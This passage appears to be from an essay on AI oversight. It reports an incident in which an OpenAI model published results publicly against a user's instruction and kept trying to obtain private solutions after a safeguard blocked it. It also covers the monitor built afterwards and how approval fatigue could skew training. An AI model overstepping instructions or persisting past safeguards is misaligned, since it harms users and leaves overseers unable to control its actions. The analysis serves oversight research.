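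In one case, the user told the model to post its results only on an internal messaging service, but the written task instructions said to publish them, and the model posted them on a public website. In another, it tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately, and kept trying after a safeguard stopped its first attempt. OpenAI uses this case to explain how every step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve.

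OpenAI paused internal use of the model. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor. The monitor examines the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue.

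OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. In the several weeks between restoring access and publishing the post on 20 July, it saw no serious circumvention. The post gives no detection rates, and the model may not have attempted the same things in the replays.

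This case is the clearest evidence from a deployed system against step 4, the assumption that acceptable actions add up to an acceptable whole. Farquhar and colleagues had produced the same kind of failure in small laboratory tasks, where they could show that ordinary training caused it. OpenAI doesn't say what part of the model's training made it persistent, so nobody can tell from this case whether MONA would have prevented the failure. People also didn't approve each of the model's steps, because automatic controls did part of the checking.

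A monitor that checks the whole sequence can detect both the open port and the default password, but it still needs the security knowledge to recognize why they are dangerous together. When it does raise an alarm, the user has to answer a harder question than whether to allow one command, but also has much more of the information needed to answer it.

### From permission to training

Of these cases, only the GPT-4o update clearly involves ratings that changed what an AI learned. Permission requests and OpenAI's monitor are ways to oversee a system in use, where a mistaken approval lets one action through. In training, a mistaken rating makes similar actions more likely, and the AI can learn to produce whatever raters tend to overrate. An error rate that is tolerable in use may therefore be too high for training. Farquhar and colleagues' warning against using a weak monitor as a source of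 reward would also apply to OpenAI's monitor if OpenAI used its alarms in training.

The reasons people make mistakes on permission requests should apply to raters more reliably than the frequency of those mistakes. Raters can also get tired, and they can't judge an effect that nobody has shown them. But professional raters may well be more careful, because rating is their job, whereas permission requests interrupt people doing other work.

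Approving a command is also different from praising it. People might approve a command because they think it is excellent or harmless, or because they want the request to disappear. Suppose a developer trained an AI on the approvals from Anthropic's experiment and assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 1. The testers approved the dangerous commands 86.4% of the time, so the AI would infer that they valued running one ln(86.4/13.6), or about 1.85, more than refusing it. From the decisions made after 50 or more requests, when they approved about 95%, it would infer a difference of about 2.9. The AI would therefore interpret the testers' fatigue as a stronger preference for damaging commands.
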